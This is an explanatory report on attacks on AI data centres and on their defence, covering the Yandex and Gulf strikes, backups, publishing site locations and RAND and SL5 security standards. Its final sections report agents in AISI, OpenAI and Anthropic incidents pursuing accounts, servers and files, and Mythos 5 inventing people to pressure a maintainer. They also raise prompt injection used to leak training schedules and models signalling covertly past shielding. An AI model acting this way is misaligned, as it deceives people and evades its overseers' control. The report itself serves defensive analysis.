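Yandex described its recovery from Ukrainian attacks on its data centres in a December broadcast, summarised in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Key services returned only towards the end of October. The company opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that usually takes months. Russia's digital ministry helped it find reserve sites for its most important systems, according to *После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026).

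Yandex Disk, which stores people's photographs and documents, kept copies of each file at different sites. By 30 November, Yandex had restored access to 99.99% of the data on it and had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost. In the cloud service, where customers arranged their own backups, Yandex recovered 97.16% of customer data. It blamed the permanent loss of the other 2.84% on badly damaged equipment and missing backups, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Yandex says customers who had used its backup tools lost no data.

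These are the company's own figures, and it benefits from blaming customers for the loss. But the comparison makes sense, because the same series of strikes hit both services and the one with copies elsewhere fared better. Yandex now backs up new virtual machines by default, although customers can opt out (TechRadar, *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*, 2026).

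### Whether Yandex lost its AI chips

Yandex trained AI models on three supercomputers, two at the site in the Ryazan region and one in the Vladimir region. They use Nvidia's A100 chips, introduced in 2020, which sanctions now make hard for Russian companies to buy. Several early reports assumed the machines were lost or badly damaged. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), citing an investigation by the Russian-language outlet T-invariant, said that soot had entered the servers because the sites cooled them with outside air. Cleaning them could take up to half a year, and replacing the chips would take years. On 16 October, Connor Martin argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that the strikes would probably set back Russian AI because Russia could not easily replace those chips.

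Ten days later, Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). No independent inspection has confirmed this, and Yandex has a reason to play down its losses. But two weeks later it admitted that it had permanently lost customers' data, which makes its account somewhat more credible. There is therefore no proof that the strikes destroyed scarce chips. Lost training time is much more likely, because the supercomputers could not train models while they were being moved, and Yandex gave no date for restarting them.

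Yandex could move its supercomputers separately because they are three independent clusters (CNews, *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях*, 2026). They are also small by current standards. The most powerful ranked 101st in the world in June 2026. A leading developer's training cluster is much larger and has power and liquid cooling built around it. Its owner could move the chips by truck, but would need another building with the power and cooling to run them.

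### Iran's threats to Stargate UAE

A site can lose value before anyone attacks it. Iran has explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the UAE was revising its original plan for a ten-square-mile campus after the Iranian attacks. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables serving them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

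Martin argues that none of the big cloud companies in the Gulf can reasonably promise customers that the disruption won't happen again. He expects the region to remain risky for data centres even after the war, and notes that insurance has become more expensive. The March strikes, in which a few drones disabled an ordinary data centre, make Iran's threats credible, but they are weak evidence of how much damage the same drones would do to a campus many times that size.

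### Plots and violence by individuals

Attackers without military forces have done far less damage. In April 2021, the FBI arrested a Texas man who had tried to get explosives from an undercover agent so he could blow up an Amazon data centre. According to the US Department of Justice, he hoped to knock out about 70% of the internet. He pleaded guilty and received a ten-year prison sentence. He had greatly overestimated the effect of destroying one data centre, since cloud companies design their services to survive such a loss. Investigators found him because a member of the public had reported his online posts, long before any sensor at the site could have detected him.

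In 2026 somebody shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a local data centre, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). The official had no fence or guards. The FBI has increased its contact with data centre operators, and one security supplier described "an incredible uptick" in enquiries, though this is better evidence of the industry's worry than of the number of attacks. One shooting and one failed bomb plot are too few to establish a trend.

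The claim that a small group could do lasting damage comes mainly from Gladstone AI, a US company that advises the government on AI risks. In April 2025 it published *America's Superintelligence Project*, in which Jeremie and Edouard Harris argued that relatively cheap sabotage could disable a leading AI data centre for months. They had visited a data centre with former special forces personnel and spoken to operators and security officials. They also told TIME that they had learned of an attempted attack on one component, which would have closed a site for months if it had succeeded.

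The paper omits the details for safety, so outsiders cannot check whether the component was as critical as described, or whether the operator had spares. People hired to find weaknesses may also underrate how well engineers improvise, as Yandex's did when they opened a new zone in 13 days. The Gulf strikes support the argument that an attack can cause lasting damage, since some of Amazon's facilities were still out of use after six months. But a state caused that damage with military drones during a war, and whether saboteurs on a small budget could match it remains unknown.

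### Why losing a training site is different

Data is usually the part that a cloud company's customers cannot replace. Computing is easier to replace because the customers run thousands of separate jobs, and each can restart on any free servers in another region. Amazon's customers moved out this way, one by one, in March and April.

A training run is a single job that needs a very large number of accelerators in one place. Few sites in the world have that many, and most of those sites are already busy with other work. The data is easier to save, since a checkpoint fits on a modest number of disks.

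Meta lost little training time to the hundreds of interruptions it had while training Llama 3. This suggests that Bloomberg Government overstates the risk when it writes that even the slightest disruption to an AI data centre can have long-term consequences for training. Short stoppages do little harm as long as the chips, the building and the checkpoint survive, but losing any one of them is a serious setback.

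Suppose a cluster of 50,000 accelerators has been training a model for 60 days when an attack stops it. The engineers save a checkpoint on site every hour and send a copy to another site once a day. An attack at a random moment destroys, on average, half the work done between two saves. Rebuilding takes six months, or 4,368 hours.

| What the developer loses | Hours | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
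| Work since the last hourly checkpoint | 0.5 | 25,000 |
| Work since the last daily copy, if the site's own checkpoints burn | 12 | 600,000 |
| The whole run, if no copy survives anywhere | 1,440 | 72 million |
| Use of the cluster during a six-month rebuild | 4,368 | 218 million |

The rebuild takes more than 8,700 times as much computing time as the interruption. If an hour on one accelerator rents for $2, the interruption costs $50,000 and the rebuild about $437 million, excluding replacement chips. Saving checkpoints more often would make almost no difference to the total, but keeping one recent copy elsewhere would protect the 72 million accelerator-hours already used.

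The copy is useful only if the developer has somewhere to run it. If the training run needed another 30 days on the full cluster, a borrowed cluster of 10,000 accelerators would take about 150 days to finish it, assuming speed is proportional to the number of chips. That is hardly better than waiting for the rebuild. A cluster of 25,000 would need 60 days.

### Copies and spare capacity

Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, considers storing copies in different regions the cheapest way to protect data. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) quotes him as recommending a distant location even though sending data there costs more. The Amazon and Yandex losses support his view.

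For an AI developer, keeping a model secret is harder than backing it up. A 10-terabyte checkpoint would take a little over two hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, but every copy is another place the model could be stolen from. Thiergart and colleagues' proposed limit on outgoing data would slow the backup as much as the theft. A developer who wants both the backup and the limit could have staff carry encrypted disks to the second site and keep the decryption key somewhere else. The copies would then be days old instead of hours old, which is a small drawback by the figures above.

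Spare capacity is much more expensive than spare copies. A developer could build several independent clusters, as Yandex did, and lose only one in an attack, but none of them could train the largest models as fast as one big cluster. The developer could also link distant sites to train one model together, but the run would then depend on every site and the lines between them, unless engineers had designed it to continue with one site missing. Companies could agree to lend each other chips in an emergency, which would be cheaper, though rivals may hesitate to put their models on each other's machines.

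Spreading a service across several sites protects it better when the same attacker can't reach them all. Three Yandex data centres in three regions were all within range of the same drones. A strike doesn't necessarily cause an outage. When a drone hit a data centre belonging to VK, another Russian internet company, on 18 October, VK said that its services stayed up as normal. Yandex is now moving to a more distributed system. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* noted that Yandex has opened its new zone without disclosing the location. Yandex has also removed data centres from its own maps.

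Companies also rarely rehearse moving to another site, according to Bloomberg Government. A developer that has never restarted a run from its remote copy does not know whether the copy works.

### Bunkers and air defence

Larry Hall, who owns a US company that sells bunker space, told Jones that an underground, nuclear-hardened data centre costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as a new building above ground. At that price, a bunker the size of an average data centre would cost around $200 million before power, cooling and servers. The cheapest facility his company had priced was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker, at $45 million. Hall said that building in the Middle East can cost more. He has a commercial interest in the subject.

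Even so, the chips cost far more than the added construction. If each of the 50,000 accelerators in the example costs $30,000, the chips cost $1.5 billion, and the extra $100 million for a bunker adds about 7%. Time is a bigger obstacle. Hall estimates that an underground site takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. Opening six months late loses the developer 218 million accelerator-hours, the same as the six-month rebuild that the bunker might prevent. If only computing time counts, the delay is worthwhile only when a devastating attack is almost certain. A bunker would also protect staff and expensive equipment, but few companies have chosen to build one.

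A bunker also leaves much of the site exposed. The power lines and the part of the cooling system that releases heat must be above ground. The Gulf strikes disrupted power as well as damaging buildings. Servers under several metres of concrete would survive such an attack, but training would stop without power or cooling.

Most owners choose cheaper measures above ground, such as vehicle barriers, reinforced doors and blast-proof windows. John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost told Jones that operators have long considered car bombs and smuggled explosives, but missiles have "not been the top priority". These measures suit the threat from individuals and small groups. Against drones, containing the damage may help more. Fire-resistant walls between halls, drainage for firefighters' water, and air intakes that staff can close quickly would limit how far the damage from one hit spreads.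 Smoke is a foreseeable danger wherever outside air cools the chips, even if the reports of soot in Yandex's servers are wrong.

Only governments can provide air defence on a useful scale, and they have other things to protect. Jesse Marks, whom Jones also quotes, argues that Gulf states should defend data centres as they already defend oil refineries and desalination plants. Russia's experience suggests that this protection would be limited. On the night of the third Yandex strike, its defence ministry claimed to have shot down 479 drones over 16 regions and Crimea, yet enough others got through to shut the data centre down.

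A good defence can still fail when many drones attack. If defenders stop 95% of drones and 20 approach one site, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Stopping 99% would cut it to about 18%. These figures assume that each drone has the same, independent chance of getting through, and a single hit would rarely destroy a whole campus. To stop 99% at every large data centre, a government would have to take interceptors away from power stations and cities, or buy many more. Taking them from power stations could leave the data centres without electricity if those stations were hit.

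## How do people find AI data centres, and does publishing their locations help attackers?

Anyone with an internet connection can find most large AI data centres, because the buildings are too big to conceal and their owners have to file public documents to build them. Publishing their locations therefore gives most attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Secrecy works better for details such as guards' schedules, which outsiders find hard to observe and owners can change.

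### Why large sites are hard to hide

Building a campus for tens of thousands of AI chips starts with clearing a large area of land, often years before the last chips arrive. The finished site needs a grid connection, backup generators, and cooling equipment that usually stands outdoors or on the roof. Together, these features distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image, according to the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI buys detailed images from commercial satellite companies and uses free, lower-resolution images to see when land clearing and construction began.

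Public records also help people find data centres. Local authorities in the United States typically require permits for air quality, water and construction, and many put the documents online. Because diesel generators pollute the air, owners who want them have to state how many they will install and how much power each can supply. Applications often include the address, the owner's name, the number of buildings and sometimes blueprints. Tax agreements and grid operators' announcements of large new customers can reveal more. Companies also publicise their own sites, and contractors advertise their work on them.

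Ordinary cloud data centres are easier to keep secret. DatacenterDynamics noted that Amazon had mostly kept its locations secret or obscured them by using other company names. In October 2018, WikiLeaks published a leaked internal Amazon list from late 2015, along with a map of the sites. The list gave the addresses and operational details of more than 100 data centres in nine countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Secret Amazon Data Center Gives Nod to Seinfeld*.

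The list was about three years old when it came out, but a list of buildings goes out of date slowly, and Amazon could not change the addresses as it would have changed leaked passwords. In the most serious attack on Amazon's sites so far, Iranian drones damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026. Neither country is among those Axios (2018) found in the document, so Iran must have found those sites some other way.

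### Epoch AI's database

The best-known public list of AI data centres is Epoch AI's. When it launched in November 2025, it covered 13 large sites in the United States, which held about 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives the list's purpose as helping the public, researchers, policymakers and investors understand the scale of construction. By late November 2026 the list covered 96 sites, whose computing equipment could draw 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. New York City's peak demand is well below that, at 11 gigawatts.

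Its researchers first look for sites in news reports, company announcements, social media posts and databases. If they know only the county, they search satellite images of the area for buildings that resemble the company's other data centres. They found one group of Amazon buildings in Mississippi this way. When images are not enough, they use AI tools to search for documents, which often give a more precise address.

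They then estimate how much computing a site can do, starting with its cooling equipment, which has to carry away the chips' heat and so indicates the size of the cluster. They count the cooling units and fans in an image, measure them, and apply a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. For one Google building with seven cooling towers, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, while a permit document implied about 212. Estimates are rarely that close, and Epoch AI says that about 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

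People can estimate the number of chips at a site from an estimate of its power. For many servers, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's power by 1.74 to account for the other equipment it needs. If a site's computing equipment can draw 100 megawatts and each chip uses 1,000 watts, this method gives about 57,000 chips.

- Estimated chips: 100,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 1.74) ≈ 57,500
- Range if the power estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way: about 41,000 to 80,000

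The database still misses many sites. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Some smaller sites never make the news, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside. 404 Media pointed out that some construction records are not public because state and local rules vary. The researchers often cannot tell which AI developer is using a site, or how much of it, because rental agreements are secret.

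Epoch AI does not discuss whether the database could help an attacker, or say that it withholds anything for that reason, in either its account of the method or its launch announcement. A written policy on this would be useful, even if Epoch AI's position is that everything it publishes was already available.

### What each kind of information is worth to an attacker

"Location" can mean anything from a site's existence to the position of each machine inside. The table separates five kinds of information that differ in how easily outsiders can get them and how long they remain true.

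| Information | How outsiders get it | How long it stays true | Attackers it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the site exists | News, permits, company statements | Decades | Individuals choosing a target |
| Its address | Permits, satellite images | Decades | Individuals and small groups |
| Its layout | Images for the outside; blueprints or staff for the inside | Years | Groups planning sabotage; states planning a strike |
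| Its guards' routines | Watching the site, or asking someone who works there | Weeks, if the owner varies them | Intruders who have to get past the guards |
| What runs there and when | Mostly insiders or hacking | Days to months | Rival states |

A state planning a missile strike gains almost nothing from a published address, since it has satellites or can buy images. It would gain more from learning that a particular site is about to finish training an important model. A lone attacker may not know there is an AI data centre nearby until a news report or map shows it. But lone attackers are also the least able to get through a fence, and damage to a single outdoor machine seldom matters much to a large campus.

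Small organised groups are the hardest case because they may have the skill to do damage but not the patience or money to search for a target. A list that ranks sites by computing power would save them time. The ranking may help them more than the addresses, because someone driving past two windowless buildings can't easily tell which one holds ten times as many chips.

This information is of little use to an outside hacker, except for details of what runs at the site and when. People who work there already know most of the information.

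### Kerckhoffs's principle and Swire's model

Cryptographers have long been wary of relying on secrets that are hard to replace. In an 1883 work on military ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher system should remain secure even if an enemy captured its description. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can change, should have to stay secret. Computer security specialists shorten this to "no security through obscurity".

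Soldiers, on the other hand, routinely hide the positions of their defences. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), the American law professor Peter Swire tries to explain when each side is right. His example is a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser may fall in, but a survivor can tell others where the pit is, who will then avoid it. The owner can restore the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones at random. A hidden camera stays useful longer than a pit because an intruder can walk past it many times without learning that it is there.

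Computers are like the path after the first trespasser, because attackers can try them repeatedly. Hiding how a firewall works therefore delays an attacker only briefly. If each automated attempt has a 1% chance of finding a gap, the chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) distinguishes four cases, based on how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

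| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: secrecy makes little difference | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: tell defenders, as privately as possible |

A data centre seems at first to belong in the military box. An attacker can try a firewall hundreds of times, but a missile may need to hit a building only once, and the owner cannot respond by moving the building. Swire's argument implies that secrecy is most valuable in this situation.

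An attacker can look for a data centre many times before attacking it. Satellite images and permit searches cost little, carry almost no risk of arrest, and leave no trace that the site's owner would see. Repeated searches make the location harder to keep secret, even if no one attacks. Builders, suppliers, local officials and neighbours also know a large site's address. If 2,000 people know it and each has an independent 0.1% chance of making it public, the chance that it stays secret is only about 14% (0.999²⁰⁰⁰). With ten people, it would be 99%.

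A reply to Swire in Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* argues that keys are good secrets because their users can change them and calculate how hard they are to guess. A navy sending a troopship across an ocean has no key to rely on, so it has to hide the route. A data centre's address is a worse secret than either because it stays the same, while a troopship's route changes with every voyage.

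The existence and address of a large site therefore belong in Swire's public-domain box. Guard routines and the timing of training runs belong in the military box, since publishing them would help attackers and no outsider needs them to improve the defences. A flaw in a cooling controller that many sites use belongs in the information-sharing box, because other owners need to know about it but a public announcement would reach attackers before some owners had fixed it.

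The security specialist Bruce Schneier is more hostile to secrecy. In *The Non-Security of Secrecy* (2004), he objected to a US government proposal to keep reports of telephone network failures secret, arguing that attackers could find the weak points anyway and that public reporting forces companies to improve. He considered it futile to hide the fact that a network has hubs, so he thought owners should identify and protect them. This argument fits the largest AI sites well. But he also conceded that secrecy can keep information from "dumb" terrorists, and a published address makes much difference only to attackers of that kind.

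His case for public scrutiny is also stronger for software than for buildings, because a company can fix a published software flaw within days but has no similar fix for a published address. Even for software, disclosure can help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack.

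### What RAND found in 2004

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies took maps and other data about important sites off the internet. The government's mapping agency asked RAND whether such information helped attackers. RAND's 2004 report, *Mapping the Risks*, is the closest thing to an empirical test of the question for physical sites.

The researchers studied demand and supply separately. For demand, they worked through hypothetical attacks on an infrastructure site, a military base and a place where crowds gather, and noted what the attackers would need to know. They used standard military methods to estimate the damage. For supply, they searched more than 5,000 federal websites and selected the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information. They also checked whether more than 300 other sources, such as companies, universities and local governments,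 offered the same information.

Fewer than 6% of the federal datasets, or at most 37, looked useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1%, or at most six, were both useful and hard to replace from another source, and the agencies had already withdrawn those. The researchers found no dataset that was essential to an attack. Because they had deliberately picked the most suspicious datasets, these shares were probably even lower across all federal data.

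The researchers explained that attackers need different information at different stages. Information for choosing and finding a target was abundant. Information for planning an attack, such as the internal layout, weak points and current security measures, was scarce. Attackers were more likely to get it by watching the site, reading engineering textbooks or talking to people who knew that type of plant. If they lacked the details for one kind of attack, they could also choose another weapon or target. The researchers made one important exception, for data that exposes a network weakness that is neither obvious nor widely known.

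They proposed three tests for deciding whether to restrict information: whether it is useful to an attacker, whether it is unique, and whether the security gain outweighs the disadvantages for everyone else. Epoch AI's database is useful for choosing a target because it shows which sites are the largest. It is less useful for planning an attack, although its annotated images identify some outdoor equipment. Few of the individual facts are unique. The ranking is harder to replace, but the research company SemiAnalysis sells a similar analysis to businesses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

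### What cheap drones and AI search may have changed

RAND considered drones, including ones that steer themselves by satellite navigation, but drones have since become far cheaper and easier to get. Someone who flies a drone over a fence doesn't need to know when the guards change shifts, so more of the information they need is widely available. RAND noted that a self-guided weapon needs precise information about its target before launch, because nobody corrects its aim on the way. The outside layout of a site has therefore become more sensitive relative to its guard routines.

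Drones are also good for observation. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to work out when a data centre has started operating. Fences and trees give owners less privacy than they did in 2004.

Still, the drones that damaged data centres in 2026 came from states at war, which did not need a public database to find their targets. If a small group with commercial drones ever seriously damages a large campus, RAND's conclusion will need more revision than it does now.

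RAND's 2004 study did not examine whether an attacker could learn something sensitive by combining many individually harmless documents. At the time, this took weeks of dull work by someone who understood the documents. AI systems can now do much of that work. Epoch AI's researchers use them to search permit databases, and an attacker could do the same.

AI tools that can search public records make scattered documents more useful to attackers. They also make a finished database less important, since more people could build their own, so taking Epoch AI's map offline would accomplish less than it would have a few years ago. Local governments have more reason to worry about floor plans left in permit files, because an AI tool may find a document that few people would ever have opened.

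### What residents need to know

A large data centre affects its neighbours through its power and water use, noise, and generator exhaust. Neighbours can't object to a project or bargain over it if they learn of it too late. Minnesota Legislature's *Nondisclosure agreements could become no-nos for municipalities* describes a town of nearly 4,000 people where discussions about a large project began in late 2023. A resident said that people there didn't find out about the data centre, a Google project, until September 2025. The city approved it four months later.

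Such delays often result from nondisclosure agreements, in which local officials promise a developer not to discuss a project. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development* reports that 25 of 31 places in Virginia with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed one. The institute campaigns for a ban. Such agreements covered four of seven major projects in Wisconsin, and some officials knew about the projects more than a year before the public did, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026).

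Miller (2026), in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, counted bills against the agreements in more than a dozen states, but by August only Delaware's legislature had passed a data centre transparency measure. A Pennsylvania bill had passed the state House and was waiting for the Senate (Spotlight PA, 2026). Microsoft has promised to stop using the agreements with local governments, while other developers say the agreements are common in the industry.

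These agreements do little for security. They hide a project while it is still a plan and there is nothing to attack, but they stop working once construction begins and the site appears in satellite images. Their timing fits commercial motives much better, such as keeping land prices down and rivals uninformed. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes between security and competitive motives for secrecy, and a company that cites security should have to say which motive it has.

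Residents also have a safety reason to know where data centres are. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), RAND's summary of its study, points out that people who live or work near a critical site need to know where it is, as do emergency services. After the strikes of 2026, a family might reasonably want to know whether the building behind their house is a possible military target.

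Neighbours need to know where a data centre is, how much electricity and water it will use, what it will emit and who is responsible for it, but they have little use for the floor plan of a data hall or a guard's patrol route. Local governments could publish the figures and let people with a legitimate reason inspect detailed drawings in person. This would also protect the drawings from automated searches, though it would make access harder for journalists and for residents who can't visit an office during working hours.

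Epoch AI could make a similar distinction by publishing its estimates of total computing power promptly but releasing the most detailed annotated images later or at a lower resolution. The estimates would be just as useful to the public, though outside researchers would find it harder to check Epoch's work. The security gain would be modest because anyone can buy the images, but the public would lose less information than if Epoch removed the sites from the map.

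### Arms control and deterrence

Governments may one day agree to limit the training of the most powerful AI models, and each would want to check that the others were complying. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences and promised not to interfere with the satellites that checked compliance or deliberately hide things from them. Satellites could also help check compliance with an AI agreement, because the largest AI data centres are visible from space.

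Satellites could reveal an undeclared campus that draws a gigawatt, but they are much worse at detecting a small violation. If an agreement capped a site at 100 megawatts, an estimate with an error factor of 1.4 could not reliably distinguish a site at the limit from one at 140 megawatts. Inspectors would also need access to the site or its records, because an image doesn't show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Many smaller clusters could together provide a lot of computing power without any one attracting attention.

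This is a strong argument for governments telling each other where their sites are, which they could do privately, but a weaker one for telling everyone. Public data would mainly help by letting researchers and smaller countries without their own spy satellites check what the great powers claim.

A more controversial argument is that data centres should be findable so that rivals can threaten them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by hacking or if necessary by bombing data centres, and that each state would hold back because it knew this. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also recommend building large AI data centres far from cities, so that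 an attack would kill fewer people, and favour more openness between rivals to prevent misjudgements.

Hidden sites would undermine this arrangement, because a state that could not find its rival's largest cluster could not threaten it and might assume the worst about what was happening there. Brookings notes that training depends far less on location than services for users do, so building training sites in remote places is at least feasible.

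A serious weakness of this argument is that a rival would have to know which site was training a dangerous model and how far the training had got, which maps don't show. If it guessed wrong, it might bomb an ordinary data centre or strike too late. The threat also works only if sites remain vulnerable, so a government that accepted this reasoning would have to welcome a weakness that every owner is trying to remove. Deterrence between states also doesn't restrain individuals or small groups, who have no data centres to lose. Even if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, only states need to know the locations.

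### Whether an AI system's knowledge of its location matters

A model may have a good deal of information about where it runs. Its training data can include news reports about its developer's sites, and an agent can often read the name of the cloud region where it is running. An agent with web access could look up the rest. A model that serves the public usually runs in several places at once, so "its location" has the clearest meaning for a training run.

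A street address wouldn't help an agent do most of the harm it could do, because reaching the control plane or a cooling system requires an account and a network route. The published reports of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI describe agents pursuing accounts, servers and files, but give no sign that any agent tried to find out where its own servers were located.

An address could matter if an AI agent tried to get people to act for it, for example by persuading a contractor to visit the site. Mythos 5 did something similar in AISI's test, when it invented several people to pressure a software maintainer. But an agent can send the site's staff a persuasive message without knowing the street address, and a guard who admits only visitors whom a known employee has confirmed by telephone would stop most attempts, whoever was behind them.

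An agent is more likely to leak information. An agent that works on a training cluster may have access to details of which model is being trained, when the run will end and where the checkpoints are saved. A hostile state would find this information the hardest to get from outside. An attacker might get the agent to send it out by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads.

Operators can reduce this risk with little effort by keeping site names and schedules out of the files and settings that a job can read, unless the job needs them. However, an agent can still infer a lot from network delays, time zones and public news, so operators can't rely on this measure alone to hide a building's location. Removing accounts that the agent does not need protects the building whether or not the agent has its location.

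## What protection do security standards ask for, and how much of it exists?

Developers still have no finished security standard specifically for AI data centres, as Guo and Tomlinson noted in July 2026. They can draw on general computer security standards, a scale that RAND published in 2024, and a few drafts that build on that scale. The strictest of these would make model weights very hard to steal, but they cover sabotage much less. Outsiders cannot check most of what developers say about their own protection.

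### RAND's five levels

To build its scale, RAND interviewed about 30 experts in security and AI. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and the experts helped estimate which attackers could use each one. A security level (SL) describes the strongest attackers that a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

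| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Login with more than a password, basic staff training, a cloud provider's usual site security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, terrorists and insiders | Tighter limits on access to weights, regular searches for intruders and hidden devices, two independent layers of security |
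| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND asks for more layers at higher security levels because states may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. If an attacker gets through any one layer half the time, they get through two independent layers in 25% of attempts and eight in about 0.4%. But eight layers that all trust the same administrator's account give little more protection than one.

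Strong protection in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A developer with weights on such devices would fail SL2's storage rule, however well it guarded its data centre.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

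They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If each person with access has an independent 0.1% chance per year of helping a thief, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 18% with 200 people and 2% with 20.

RAND considered only theft, so a high level on its scale is little evidence that a site would survive an attack on its power or cooling. At SL5, RAND puts security well ahead of availability. For example, it forbids connecting outside devices to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. This protects the weights but could prolong an outage caused by sabotage.

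RAND also says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An auditor would therefore have no agreed test for SL3, and a developer that says it has reached that level is giving its own judgement.

### What the SL5 draft asks for

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the draft SL5 standard, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In version 0.1, from March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. They add their requirements to NIST's general catalogue of security controls and leave many ordinary controls for later versions.

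Any computer with a network path to protected weights or secrets must be in a "Red Zone", a room or building with an unbroken enclosure of walls, floor and ceiling. It may have windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through a vestibule between two interlocking doors, with sensors that detect anyone following another person in. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

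The rooms also need shielding, because computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. Racks that process protected models need a second shield that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might be able to vary these signals to communicate secretly, so the shield would also help contain the model.

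The network has no outside connection, but it can link several sites and offices. Each link between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

Within this network, the computers that use the weights directly sit in "weight enclaves". The enclaves run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Engineers can't use interactive coding tools there, so they can't try out a change on the spot. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest clearance.

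The hardware limit on outgoing data applies at the edge of each enclave. The draft gives no figure for it, because the right limit depends on the threat and the model's size. The method assumes that the weights are much larger than the answers that legitimately leave the enclave. To save bandwidth, a developer could remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them out.

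Each enclave has to be in a single building, and anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. This could rule out training one model across several sites, which Microsoft's linked data centres are designed to do. The draft suggests a speculative workaround in which sites exchange training updates by disk once a day.

The chips would have to protect the weights even from the server in which the chips are installed. Each chip would decrypt data only inside itself and reject any firmware that its manufacturer had not signed. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips do not meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial security designs usually assume that nobody will physically attack the chip. Developers have to request new features before the manufacturer finishes a design, so suitable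 chips may not arrive in time.

The draft leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. A developer could therefore meet the draft's room requirements while all of its shielded rooms depend on one vulnerable cooling system. The draft also leaves open whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

Another open question is who should certify a site. For now, the company's chief security officer or site manager would do so. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The company's certification would be weaker because the person signing works for the company that wants the site to open.

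### A misaligned model inside the air gap

The draft has no measures specific to misaligned models yet, so it relies on its defences against states to cover them too. These defences work much better against theft than against sabotage. A hardware limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or a model is sending the data. Vestibules and background checks control people, so they do nothing about a program that is already running inside.

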